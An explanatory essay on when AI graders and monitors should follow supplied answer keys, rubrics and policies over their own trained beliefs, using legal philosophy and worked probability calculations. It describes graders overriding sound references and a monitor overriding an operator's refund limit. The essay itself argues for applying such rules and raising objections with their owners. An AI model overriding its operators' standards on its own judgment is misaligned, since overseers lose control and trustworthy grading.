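# When AI evaluators should defer to supplied standards over their own beliefs

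## What an AI evaluator is given and how it can disagree

An AI evaluator is a language model that grades another system's output or checks its conduct. Whoever sets one up usually supplies a standard, such as a list of correct answers, and occasionally that standard contradicts what the model learned in training. In an example from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a grader receives a question and the answer it should treat as correct, "Lando Norris", a racing driver. The answer under test is also "Lando Norris", but the grader marks it incorrect because it believes the right answer is someone else.

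The researchers planted the wrong name to see which source the grader would follow. They also print the grader's reasoning for another item, which asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. They had replaced the original listed answer, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, and the answer under test also names Bing Russell. The grader correctly wrote that the listed name is wrong, that the answer repeats it and that the right name is Shere Khan. It then marked the answer "Incorrect". Lee and colleagues define the grader's task as comparing the answer with the list, so by their definition the verdict is a mistake.

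### The prompt and the verdict

A grader is an ordinary language model with a prompt that contains the question, the candidate answer to be graded, the supplied standard and an instruction. Lee and colleagues write this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r is a reference answer, c is the candidate answer and v is the model's verdict.

The grader prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) is only a few paragraphs long. It lists other acceptable answers beside the main one and requires a one-word grade, CORRECT or INCORRECT. Lee and colleagues use a longer template from OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which adds a third grade for responses that don't commit to an answer. Much of it is worked examples and rules about how close a match has to be. If the listed answer is 120k, for instance, 124k counts as correct and 113k does not. The template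 has no instructions for a grader that disbelieves the listed answer.

Verdicts also take other forms. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), the judges give an explanation before their verdict, and in half of the set-ups they pick the more correct of two responses. Other graders return a score between 0 and 1, or a "needs review" status that leaves the answer unscored.

The arrangement works because the grader has information that the model under test lacks. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, the grader runs in a fresh conversation after the exam. Its prompt contains the verified answer and a worked solution, neither of which the tested model saw. Comparing an answer with a solution is easier than finding the solution, so a fairly weak model can grade a stronger one if the solution is right.

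A monitor has the same parts, but it reads a message or a log of an AI agent's actions instead of a question and an answer, and it decides whether the conduct broke a rule.

Supplied standards come in three kinds. A reference answer, which many papers call the key or the gold answer, is the answer listed as correct for a question. For example, the reference answer for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) is 3. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a response. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) pairs each of 15 science questions with a checklist of ten elements, and the judge rules on each element separately. For a question about photosynthesis, one element might be "names carbon dioxide as an input". A policy is a set of written rules about which content or conduct counts as a violation. One rule might be "the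 agent may not refund more than $50 without a manager's approval".

### Where the disagreement comes from

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without being told. The name comes from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Calling this knowledge the model's "own beliefs" is convenient, and it need only mean that the model gives a certain answer when nobody supplies one.

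How often an evaluator disagrees with reference answers is easy to measure, at least for questions with short answers. Lee and colleagues put each question to the evaluator on its own and compared its reply with the dataset's original, unswapped reference answer. GPT-5's reply differed on 351 of 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a set of general factual questions, and on 100 of 1,000 science questions from SciQ. Some differences are slight. For example, when asked for a word that means the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the dataset has "separationism". Still, the counts suggest that an evaluator will often disagree with the reference answers in an ordinary, unaltered benchmark.

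Such a difference affects the verdict only for some candidate answers. Suppose the reference answer is X and the grader believes Y. A candidate that answers X is correct by the reference but wrong by the grader's belief, and the reverse holds for a candidate that answers Y. A candidate that answers Z is incorrect by both. A conflict is a case in which the supplied standard and the evaluator's own belief lead to different verdicts, so the number of conflicts a grader meets depends on the candidates as well as the answer key.

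Conflicts with rubrics and policies are slightly different, because the evaluator's belief is about what is good or harmless, and there may be no fact to look up. A judge may think a response is excellent even though it lacks two of the ten elements the rubric lists. A monitor may see nothing wrong with a $60 refund to a customer who plainly deserved it, despite the rule about managers.

### Overriding a sound standard, following a faulty one

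An evaluator overrides a standard when it gives the verdict its own belief supports instead of the one the standard supports. This is a mistake if the standard was sound. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that can lead a grader to make this mistake. They took familiar puzzles and changed a phrase or so in each. In one, two cars start from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must say when they will meet. In the familiar version, the cars drive towards each other and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, and the reference answer is that they never meet. A grader that recites the familiar solution will mark the right answer wrong. Yan and colleagues report that their judge, GPT-4o, questioned the problem instead of the student's answer unless explicitly told not to question the reference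 answer. They don't report how often this happened. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that, in a small sample of 50 annotated examples, GPT-4o leaned towards its own parametric knowledge where its verdicts differed from those of the human annotators.

The opposite mistake is to follow a standard that is itself wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show a grader the question "What is the largest city in Ohio?" and the correct answer, "Columbus". The grader gives it a score of 0 because the list of accepted answers is out of date and has only Cleveland, in several spellings. The answers came from EVOUNA, a dataset whose labels record whether an answer agrees with the reference list. The reference lists mostly err by leaving out correct answers. When people looked up the facts, they found that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect were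 correct, while only about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong.

Monitors can also defer too little or too much. One that allows the $60 refund has overridden a rule its operator intended. If a typing error changed the limit to $5, a monitor that applies the rule literally will flag nearly every refund the agent makes.

The cars and the Ohio question look the same to the grader because in both cases the reference conflicts with its own belief. The grader's belief is at fault in the cars case, while the reference list is at fault in the Ohio case. An instruction to "be accurate" doesn't help, because it doesn't specify whether the verdict should be accurate about the match between candidate and reference or about the world. The prompt behind the Columbus verdict included both readings. Feng and colleagues told the grader to judge "using only the supplied evidence", which was the reference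 list and supports a 0 for Columbus, but also to accept "true alternative answers", which supports a 1.

Some instructions require the grader to defer to the answer key. *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a benchmark of medical research questions, borrows most of its grading prompt from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The prompt forbids the grader to solve the problem or to argue for any answer other than the listed one. A grader that obeys will never override a correct answer, but it will also reproduce every error in the key. This is a problem for Humanity's Last Exam, because *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of its physics questions closely and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

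Telling a model in the prompt to defer to the reference also doesn't guarantee that it will. Krumdick and colleagues' prompt includes the sentence "The reference answer is always correct." They then supplied some deliberately wrong references, one of which swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, two American ways of saving for old age. GPT-4o identified the error, overruled the reference and passed the response, which was right. They saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o. They instructed their human graders more carefully, asking them to grade as if the reference were correct and record any error in the notes, which keeps the verdicts uniform without losing the objection.

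Neither the answer key nor the model's own belief is reliable enough to settle a disagreement on its own. Keys contain errors, as the physics questions show. MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, had 0 as the reference answer for the triangle question above until Krumdick and colleagues corrected it. Grading models also make frequent mistakes on hard material. In the same work, GPT-4o answered 68% of 160 business and finance questions correctly, so its belief can justify overriding a key in some cases but is wrong in many others.

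### Accuracy, error rates and kappa

Researchers test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with a set of labels, usually from people, that they treat as correct. *Judging the Judges* (2024) describes this in general terms, with one annotator as the reference and the other annotator's verdicts sorted into true and false positives and negatives. For a grader, "positive" means the verdict "correct", so a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader passes, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. For a monitor, "positive" normally means "violation", so a false positive is a false alarm. Papers do not always state which verdict they count as positive.

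In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, a language model graded GPT-4o's answers and human raters labelled the same answers. The cells give percentages of all answers.

| Grader's verdict | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that agree with the labels, 61.2% + 27.1%, or 88.3%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passed, 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3%. The false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejected, 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%. So this grader is strict, which accuracy alone would not show.

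Accuracy also flatters a grader when most answers fall into one class. A program that marked every answer "correct" would score 72% here without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate to expect if the two sets of verdicts had the same totals but no connection with each other. In the example pₒ is 0.883. By chance, grader and people would both choose "correct" with probability 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447, and both "incorrect" with probability 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106, so pₑ is 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance, which is what the program that marks everything "correct" gets. The two people who rated the answers reached 0.88 with each other, so the grader falls somewhat short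 of a second human rater.

Kappa scores also show why people give evaluators a standard. When Krumdick and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to questions it had answered wrongly, its kappa with human annotators was 0.21 without a reference answer and 0.67 with one written by a person. On questions it had answered correctly, the gain was smaller, from 0.46 to 0.59. A good reference helps most on questions the grader gets wrong, and the grader is also likely to disagree with the reference on those questions.

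All of these measures can miss a problem with conflicts. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, 500 of which are correct, and 20 of the 1,000 involve a conflict. If it gets all 20 conflict cases wrong and everything else right, its accuracy is 98% and its kappa is 0.96. The problem would be visible only if the conflict cases were counted separately.

The choice of labels matters just as much. The 0 for Columbus is a correct rejection if the labels record agreement with the reference list, but a false negative if they record facts. In *Wrong and More Confident*, a second model confirmed 1,485 of the 1,491 answers that the first had marked correct in a comparison sample. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the choice of grader, but it does not show that the key is correct, because two graders following the same faulty key would agree just as well.

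The designer of an evaluator first has to decide whether the standard defines a correct verdict or is only evidence of one, and then estimate how often the standard and the evaluator's own beliefs are right. These judgments determine whether the evaluator should apply the standard regardless of its beliefs, weigh the two against each other, or escalate the case to a person or a better-informed checker. After choosing among these options, the designer can write the instruction and then test the evaluator on cases where the standard and its beliefs conflict.

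## Deciding whether the standard defines correctness or is evidence of it

A supplied standard can be defining or evidential. A defining standard determines which verdicts are correct, so the evaluator's beliefs about the world are irrelevant. An evidential standard is evidence about a truth that exists independently of it, so it can be wrong. The same answer key can be defining in one project and evidential in another, depending on whether the designer wants to know if an answer matches the key or if it is true.

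### One old answer key, three questions

Suppose an answer key from 2023 gives "Jens Stoltenberg" as the answer to "Who is the secretary general of NATO?" Mark Rutte took over in October 2024, and the evaluator knows this from its training. One system under test answers "Jens Stoltenberg" and another answers "Mark Rutte".

If the designer asks whether each response matches the key, Stoltenberg is correct and Rutte is incorrect, regardless of what the evaluator knows about NATO. The evaluator can still note that the entry looks out of date, as long as the note doesn't change the verdict.

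If the designer asks whether each response is true today, the key is an old record about a post whose holder changes, so the evaluator has good reason to override it and mark "Rutte" correct. But once Rutte has a successor, an evaluator whose training ended before the change will be out of date too. When the answer matters and the evaluator can't look it up, it should escalate the case.

Now suppose the company that runs both systems has a rule that responses must never say who holds a public office and must link to the institution's website instead. The evaluator thinks this is foolish, since the user asked a simple question. If the designer asks whether each response complies, the answer is no for both, even if the evaluator is right that the company would be better off without the rule. The evaluator should raise its objection with whoever can change the rule.

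| Question for the evaluator | "Jens Stoltenberg" | "Mark Rutte" | What to do about the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match the key? | Correct | Incorrect | Follow the key and note that it looks old |
| Is it true today? | Incorrect | Correct | Weigh the key against other evidence, or escalate |
| Does it comply with the house rule? | Violation | Violation | Apply the rule and tell its owner |

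*Task Matters* uses the same idea in an experiment that places one conflict in several tasks. In its running example, a model's parametric knowledge attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, while a passage in the prompt attributes them to a witch's dance party. If the task is to extract the passage's answer, the dance party is the right output. If the task is to ignore the passage and answer from parametric knowledge, the boulder is right. If the task requires both sources, the model should give both answers and explain that they conflict. According to the paper, earlier studies mostly used questions about a passage and implicitly assumed that the model should follow the passage.

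### Hart's scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a closely related distinction in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), to argue against the slogan that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He begins with a game that has no official scorer, in which the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. The game then gets a scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own view of the score no longer affects the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

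Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. The scorer's rulings in that game can't be wrong, because no separate rule determines the correct score.

A ruling can therefore be final without being infallible, and most answer keys are like that. A designer can require the grader to mark by the key in every case, even if the key is wrong about NATO. The key then defines the right verdict for the grader, but it is only evidence for anyone who wants to know about the world. A few standards, such as a publisher's decision to use British spelling in its reports, can't be false at all, because there is no further fact that they could contradict.

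The evaluator also resembles Hart's scorer. A grader that follows its own beliefs whenever it disagrees with the key turns the benchmark into what Hart calls "scorer's discretion", and the score then measures the grader's opinions. Hart accepts that cricket with an occasional bad call is still cricket, but if bad calls become frequent, or the scorer rejects the rule, the players are playing a different game. Likewise, a grader can occasionally override the key and still be grading the same test, though imperfectly. If it does so systematically, it is running a different test. Hart adds that scoring rules have a core of settled meaning and a margin where the scorer has to choose, and the same is true of rubrics.

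None of this explains why anyone should accept a final ruling that may be mistaken. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, is the most useful source on that question.

### Raz's arbitrator

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz considers two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should decide based on reasons that already apply to them, such as who promised what and who has paid. The decision then replaces those reasons. If the loser could reopen the dispute by pointing to an unpaid bill the arbitrator had already considered, the arbitration would have been useless. Raz calls the decision an exclusionary reason because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even good ones.

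The exclusion covers only action. The loser may still believe that the arbitrator got it wrong, and may say so. Similarly, Krumdick and colleagues' human graders graded by the reference and wrote their objections in the notes.

Raz also lets the parties disregard the decision in some circumstances, such as when the arbitrator was drunk or had taken a bribe, or when important new evidence turns up. Rutte's appointment is new evidence of this kind, since nobody writing a key in 2023 could have taken it into account. When the designer wants to know what is true today, an evaluator that overrides the key for this reason is using information the author didn't have, rather than second-guessing the author's judgment. The case is different if the evaluator disagrees with the author about evidence they both had.

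Raz's normal justification thesis gives a general reason to accept an arbitrator. It holds that the normal way to establish one person's authority over another is to show that the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. A patient, for example, will usually do better by following a doctor's prescription than by reading up on the drugs and choosing one.

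The thesis applies almost directly to standards that are evidence of correctness. A grader that aims for true verdicts should follow the key when that would give it more of them than its own judgment would. This depends on whether the key or the grader's judgment has the lower error rate, which the grader's certainty about a particular question doesn't settle.

The thesis fits house rules less well. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that the thesis doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. A company is not a democracy, but its rule about office-holders raises a similar problem. The rule binds the evaluator because the company is responsible for its systems and may decide how they answer questions about politics. It would still bind the evaluator even if someone proved that the evaluator would have written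 a better rule. The company's right to make such rules has limits, including legal ones, but a foolish rule can still be within them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether exclusionary reasons exist. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* describes the idea as widely accepted but contentious, and summarises several objections. Noam Gur denies that it is reasonable to shut out valid reasons completely. Emran Mian and Stephen Perry argue that the reasons Raz describes are ordinary ones that outweigh the others. Perry's *Second-Order Reasons* (1989) concerns reasons about which other reasons to act on. He argues that people in institutions commonly rely on such reasons without being isolated from the underlying considerations, and need some familiarity with those considerations to do so.

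This dispute hardly matters when the standard defines correctness. If the task is to match the answer key, the evaluator's belief about NATO isn't a reason for either verdict, so there is nothing to exclude or outweigh. When the standard is evidence of correctness, the belief is relevant, and the designer has to decide whether the evaluator should count it.

### Clear mistakes and great ones

Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones in replying to the view that an authority's rulings should stop binding people when they are wrong enough. His example is a sum of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though the error may be less than one. Another total may be off by several thousand and look normal until someone adds up the numbers again.

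An exception for great mistakes would defeat the purpose of having an authority, because people would have to redo the authority's reasoning to find out whether the exception applied. An exception for clear mistakes would still save them that work, because they can recognize a clear mistake without redoing the reasoning. Raz argues that legitimate authority could be limited in this way, but takes no position on whether it is.

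The reference answer for the area of the MT-Bench triangle used to be 0. A grader can see that this is impossible without calculating the area, because the triangle's corners don't lie on a line. If the reference answer had been 4, the grader would have had to calculate the area to find the error. A designer who treats the answer key as evidence can therefore tell the grader to follow it unless an entry is obviously impossible, such as a negative distance or a city given as the answer to a question about a person, and to escalate those cases.

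Some of Lee and colleagues' altered references differ in the same way. One of their questions is about the best goalkeeper, and the original answer is Gianluigi Buffon. They replaced him with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, in one version and with Jens Lehmann, who was a well-known goalkeeper, in another. If a grader treats the reference as evidence about goalkeepers, the first replacement is a clear mistake, but the second could pass for a correct answer unless the grader knows something about the subject.

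"Clear" has to mean more than that the evaluator is sure. GPT-4o questioned Yan and colleagues' altered puzzles even though they were sound. Judges have had trouble with a similar word. Appeal courts in England and Scotland reject a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "plainly wrong", and the article *Plainly Wrong* describes this test as still opaque after many restatements by the courts. If experienced judges find "plainly" hard to apply, a grader's prompt should probably avoid it and list the specific faults that justify escalation.

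### Does an ideal grader always follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues assume in their experiments that an ideal judge relies on the reference it is given and not on its prior knowledge. They state this for protocols that define correctness solely as agreement with the reference, where it is true by definition. The assumption is false if the designer wants to know whether the answer is true. A wrong name planted in the reference, such as "Lando Norris", is then bad evidence, and a grader that trusts it will repeat the error.

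The study is motivated by reasons that draw on both roles. One reason is that facts change over time and vary between regions, so the accepted answer to a question may shift. This is an evidential argument for deferring, because it assumes that the reference is more up to date than the model. That assumption fails for the 2023 NATO key, so the same argument supports overriding that key. The study also mentions datasets that deliberately contain counterfactual answers. In those datasets the reference stipulates the correct answer, and a grader should follow it however recent its own training is.

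In discussing the limits of their work, Lee and colleagues make the broader claim that a judge's role in reference-based grading is to assess answers by the reference "regardless of its alignment with prior beliefs". They suggest training judges on cases where the reference conflicts with what they know, so that they treat it as an authority and stop weighing it against their own knowledge. This makes sense for a model that will only compare answers with a key. But people will also ask a general-purpose model whether an answer is true, and training it to defer everywhere could make it worse at judging that. It would be better to train the model to tell the two tasks apart and do the one it has been given. Lee and colleagues' test can't measure that ability on its own, because the right verdict in every case is the one that follows the reference.

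### What a reported accuracy claims

A serious objection to treating any factual key as a defining standard is that the resulting scores can mislead people who have never seen the grading prompt. Lee and colleagues calculate a judge's accuracy as the share of its verdicts that agree with the reference it was given, altered or not, and anyone who reads the paper will understand this. But when a developer announces that a model has 90% accuracy on a medical test, without mentioning that the designer defined "correct" as "matches the key", readers will take the score as a measure of how often the model is right about medicine. A grader that passed answers it believed to be false has then helped to produce a misleading number.

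Umpires' calls raise much the same problem. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on judicial decisions, discusses the philosopher John Searle's example of an umpire who says "You are out". The call makes the player out for the purposes of the game, and it also describes the player as out under the rules. In court this leads to a paradox, because if a judge's declaration makes a defendant guilty, a judge who convicts an innocent person seems to have said something true.

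The paper's solution is to distinguish two discussions. In the dispute between the parties, the judge's decision is a declaration that ends the matter. When someone questions the decision, it is an assertion that the judge has to defend. A wrongly convicted defendant is legally guilty until someone overturns the verdict, but the assertion that they are guilty was false from the start.

A grader's "Correct" is like the declaration, since it settles one entry on a score sheet. The published accuracy is an assertion that someone has to be able to defend. The natural reply to the objection is that this is the job of whoever validates the key, and there are practical reasons to keep that job separate from grading. If every grader amended the key according to its own beliefs, scores from different graders would no longer be comparable. A validator also has time to look things up or ask a specialist,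 and can correct an entry once for all responses, including those already graded.

The reply works only if somebody validates the key. Suppose 30 of its 1,000 entries are wrong and a grader follows it faithfully. A model that answers every question correctly will score 97%, while a model that shares all the key's errors can score 100%. A developer who hasn't checked the key should report "agreement with the answer key" instead of "accuracy". A developer who has checked it can report accuracy, along with an estimate of the key's error rate.

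### How to tell which kind of standard one has

It helps to know who wrote the standard and whether that person could make it correct by writing it. A company can require a manager's approval for refunds over $50 just by adopting the rule, but an annotator can't make Stoltenberg secretary general by putting his name in an answer key. Knowing who wrote a factual key also helps in judging how far to trust it. Raz holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can know that it is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Whatever the condition's merits in politics, a grader that receives an answer with no author or date has very little basis for judging its reliability. The designer can often include the author and date in the prompt.

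Whether to treat the key as defining correctness also depends on how the score will be used. A team checking whether this week's version of a model gives the same answers as last week's can treat the key as defining, because the team only needs a fixed point of comparison. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how many of its answers are true, so it has to treat the key as evidence. Training is easy to misclassify because the grader may only be matching answers to a key. But if the grader's verdicts serve as rewards, the model will learn the key's errors, so someone has to treat the key as evidence and check it before training starts.

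The most revealing test is whether the standard's author could consider it mistaken, which the designer can often find out by showing the author a disputed case. The person who wrote the NATO entry meant to give the current secretary general, and would want to change it on hearing about Rutte. The author of the house rule may well keep it even after hearing that the evaluator finds it foolish. Lee and colleagues would also keep "Lando Norris" if a grader objected, since they put the wrong name there on purpose. Even a defining standard can contain a slip that its author would want to fix. A manager who typed $5 instead of $50 would correct the limit, because the intended rule was $50.

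The designer may have to apply this test to each criterion in a rubric. Someone who wrote "gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C" would withdraw that criterion on learning that the figure is 100 °C. The same person could keep "answers in under 200 words" even if the evaluator strongly preferred longer answers.

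## Calculating the odds that the standard is right and when to ask for review

When a standard is evidence of the truth, the designer needs to know how likely it is to be right when the evaluator disagrees with it. An answer key's overall accuracy isn't enough to determine this, because the key is wrong much more often in those cases than it is overall.

### The chance that a disputed reference is right

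Let r be the probability that a reference answer is correct and e the probability that the evaluator's own answer is correct, both for the kind of question at hand. Assume for now that the two err independently and that two wrong answers never coincide. Both are then right with probability re, and they agree. In every other case they disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is 1 − re. The reference alone is right with probability r(1 − e), which gives

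P(reference right | conflict) = r(1 − e) / (1 − re)

Suppose r is 0.97 and e is 0.90. Out of 1,000 questions, the reference and the evaluator are both right on 873. Only the reference is right on 97, only the evaluator on 27, and neither on 3. The last three groups add up to 127 disagreements, and the reference is right in 97 of them, or 76%.

The result depends heavily on e. The table keeps r at 0.97.

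| Evaluator's reliability (e) | Reference right | Evaluator right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.97 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 0.99 | 24% | 75% | 1% |

An evaluator that has to choose will be right more often if it follows the reference when the reference's error rate is lower than its own, and overrides it when the reference's error rate is higher. For example, if a grader that is right 90% of the time overrode an answer key that is right 97% of the time whenever they disagreed, it would be wrong more than three times for every time it was right.

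Even so, this key is wrong in about a quarter of its conflicts with the grader, although only 3% of its entries are errors. The 127 conflicts include all 30 of its errors but only 97 of its 970 correct answers, because the grader agrees with the other 873. A designer who looks only at the conflicts will therefore think the key is much less accurate than it is.

The grader's accuracy and the key's error rate must both be estimated for the kind of question being graded. A grader that is right 90% of the time on a mixed test might be right on 99% of the arithmetic and 40% of the questions about minor medieval rulers. If the key is equally reliable on both, the grader should override it on arithmetic and follow it on the rulers. GPT-4o answered 68% of Krumdick and colleagues' business and finance questions correctly. At that accuracy, a key with 3% errors would be right in 91% of disagreements.

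### Yes/no questions and the evaluator's confidence

When a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers always coincide, so exactly one side of every disagreement is right. The odds in favour of the reference are then its own odds of being right divided by the evaluator's:

odds = [r / (1 − r)] / [e / (1 − e)]

With r = 0.97 and e = 0.90, the odds are about 32 divided by 9, or 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 78%.

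The odds form needs care when one answer is rare. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 messages, catches 8 of the 10 violations and raises 18 false alarms. Its accuracy is 98%, but only 31% of its alarms are right. To assess a dispute over an alarm, the designer needs separate error rates for violations and harmless messages, and the share of messages that are violations.

An average also hides differences between individual questions. If the evaluator reports a confidence for each answer, the designer can use it for e, provided it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Language models are often overconfident as judges. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo pick the better of two chatbot responses and took the probability it gave its choice as its confidence. This differed from its rate of agreement with people by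 22 percentage points on average. Asking the model to state its confidence worked no better, and the stated confidence was only slightly better than a coin toss at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones.

This kind of error can reverse the decision. If a grader reports 99% confidence on a group of questions but is right on 90% of them, a designer who uses the 99% figure will calculate a 24% chance that the reference is right, when the true chance is 76%.

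A model's confidence can still be informative after someone has checked it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, compared the labels in four datasets with the verdicts of a group of language models, and two of the researchers settled the disagreements without seeing which label came from which side. They sided with the models in 28% of the disputes in one dataset and 62% in another. Where the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed dataset labels were wrong. A designer with a few hundred settled disputes can use them to estimate the odds that the standard is right at each level of confidence.

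### When the candidate makes the evaluator's mistakes

The calculation so far leaves out the answer given by the candidate, the system under test. In any conflict, that answer matches either the standard's or the evaluator's, so it is further evidence about which is right. If it matches the evaluator's, that may seem to support the evaluator's answer.

How much this is worth depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let c be the chance that the candidate gives the right answer when the evaluator does, and m the chance that it repeats the evaluator's mistake when the evaluator is wrong. The odds that the reference is right, as opposed to the evaluator, become

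r(1 − e)m / [e(1 − r)c]

This table uses r = 0.97, e = 0.90 and c = 0.80.

| Chance that the candidate repeats the evaluator's mistake (m) | Reference right | Evaluator right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 81% |
| 0.30 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.80 | 76% | 21% |

If the candidate rarely makes the same mistakes as the evaluator, their agreement is strong enough evidence to overturn the reference. When m equals c, their agreement adds no evidence, and the original 76% is unchanged. An evaluator that grades its own answers, or those of a closely related model, is near that point.

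Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. If a candidate is wrong on half of the questions that the evaluator gets wrong, a 60% overlap gives m = 0.30, the middle row of the table. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers in place of the real key inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

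The odds favor the reference more strongly when the candidate agrees with it, because the evaluator then has two sources against it. Suppose the candidate is right on half the questions that the evaluator gets wrong and repeats 5% of the reference's errors. The reference is then right in 97% of these conflicts. An evaluator should therefore be much more reluctant to fail a candidate that agrees with the reference than to pass one that agrees with the evaluator, unless the candidate saw the reference in training and is repeating its errors from memory.

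### Estimating reliability without trusted labels

The simplest way to find the odds, which doesn't require knowing r or e, is to have an expert settle a random sample of conflicts. If the expert sides with the reference in 38 out of 50, the reference is right in about 76% of conflicts, give or take 12 points.

Without an expert, the designer has only the answers themselves. Two sources are not enough. An agreement rate of 87.6% on yes/no questions fits a reference that is right 97% of the time and an evaluator that is right 90% of the time, but it fits the reverse equally well. A third source can break the tie. If two sources with accuracies p and q err independently, their agreement rate a satisfies

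2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Three sources give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. Suppose the reference agrees with the evaluator on 87.6% of questions and with a second model on 82.9%, while the two models agree with each other on 78%. Then (2r − 1)² = 0.752 × 0.658 / 0.56, or about 0.884, so r, the reference's accuracy, is 0.97. The same steps give 0.90 for the evaluator and 0.85 for the second model. This also assumes the sources do better than chance, because three sources that are usually wrong could agree at the same rates.

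The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general version of this method in 1979 for human raters. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates from that guess. It then makes a new guess that gives more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the models make mistakes independently. In the example, the two models are both wrong on 1.5% of questions. If they were both wrong on 5.5%, with their individual accuracies unchanged, they would agree on 86% of questions. The equations would then treat their shared errors as evidence against the reference, estimating its accuracy at 0.91 and the evaluator's at 0.95. From these estimates, the designer would conclude that the reference is right in 34% of its disagreements with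 the evaluator, when it is actually right in 78%.

Asking one model repeatedly makes this worse. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models ten times each whether a response matched a reference answer. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the ten verdicts carried no more information than one or two independent verdicts. A statistical model in the Dawid and Skene tradition that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings. Adding one parameter for the correlation greatly improved the estimates on the balanced set, where 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the true value 90% of the time. This version needs at least five verdicts per item. It also measures only how well a judge applies a reference, because "correct"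 in the data meant matching the reference.

A panel of different models provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The paper's ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91–93% of the test comparisons, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07, so a weaker model may be the more useful third source if it does better than chance.

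Another approach uses a second population instead of a third source. Two classifiers and two groups of items with different shares of positives give as many observed frequencies as unknowns. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried this on census records, using classifiers that predicted who earned over $50,000 and dividing the records by sex to form the two groups. The intervals for the error rates missed the true values.

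Some conclusions don't depend on assuming that the reference and the evaluator make errors independently. If they disagree on 12.7% of questions, at least one is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 12.7%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to find every combination of judge accuracies that is logically consistent with a set of verdicts, including combinations with correlated errors. These combinations can show that a claim about a judge is impossible, but they usually can't show which side is right in a disagreement.

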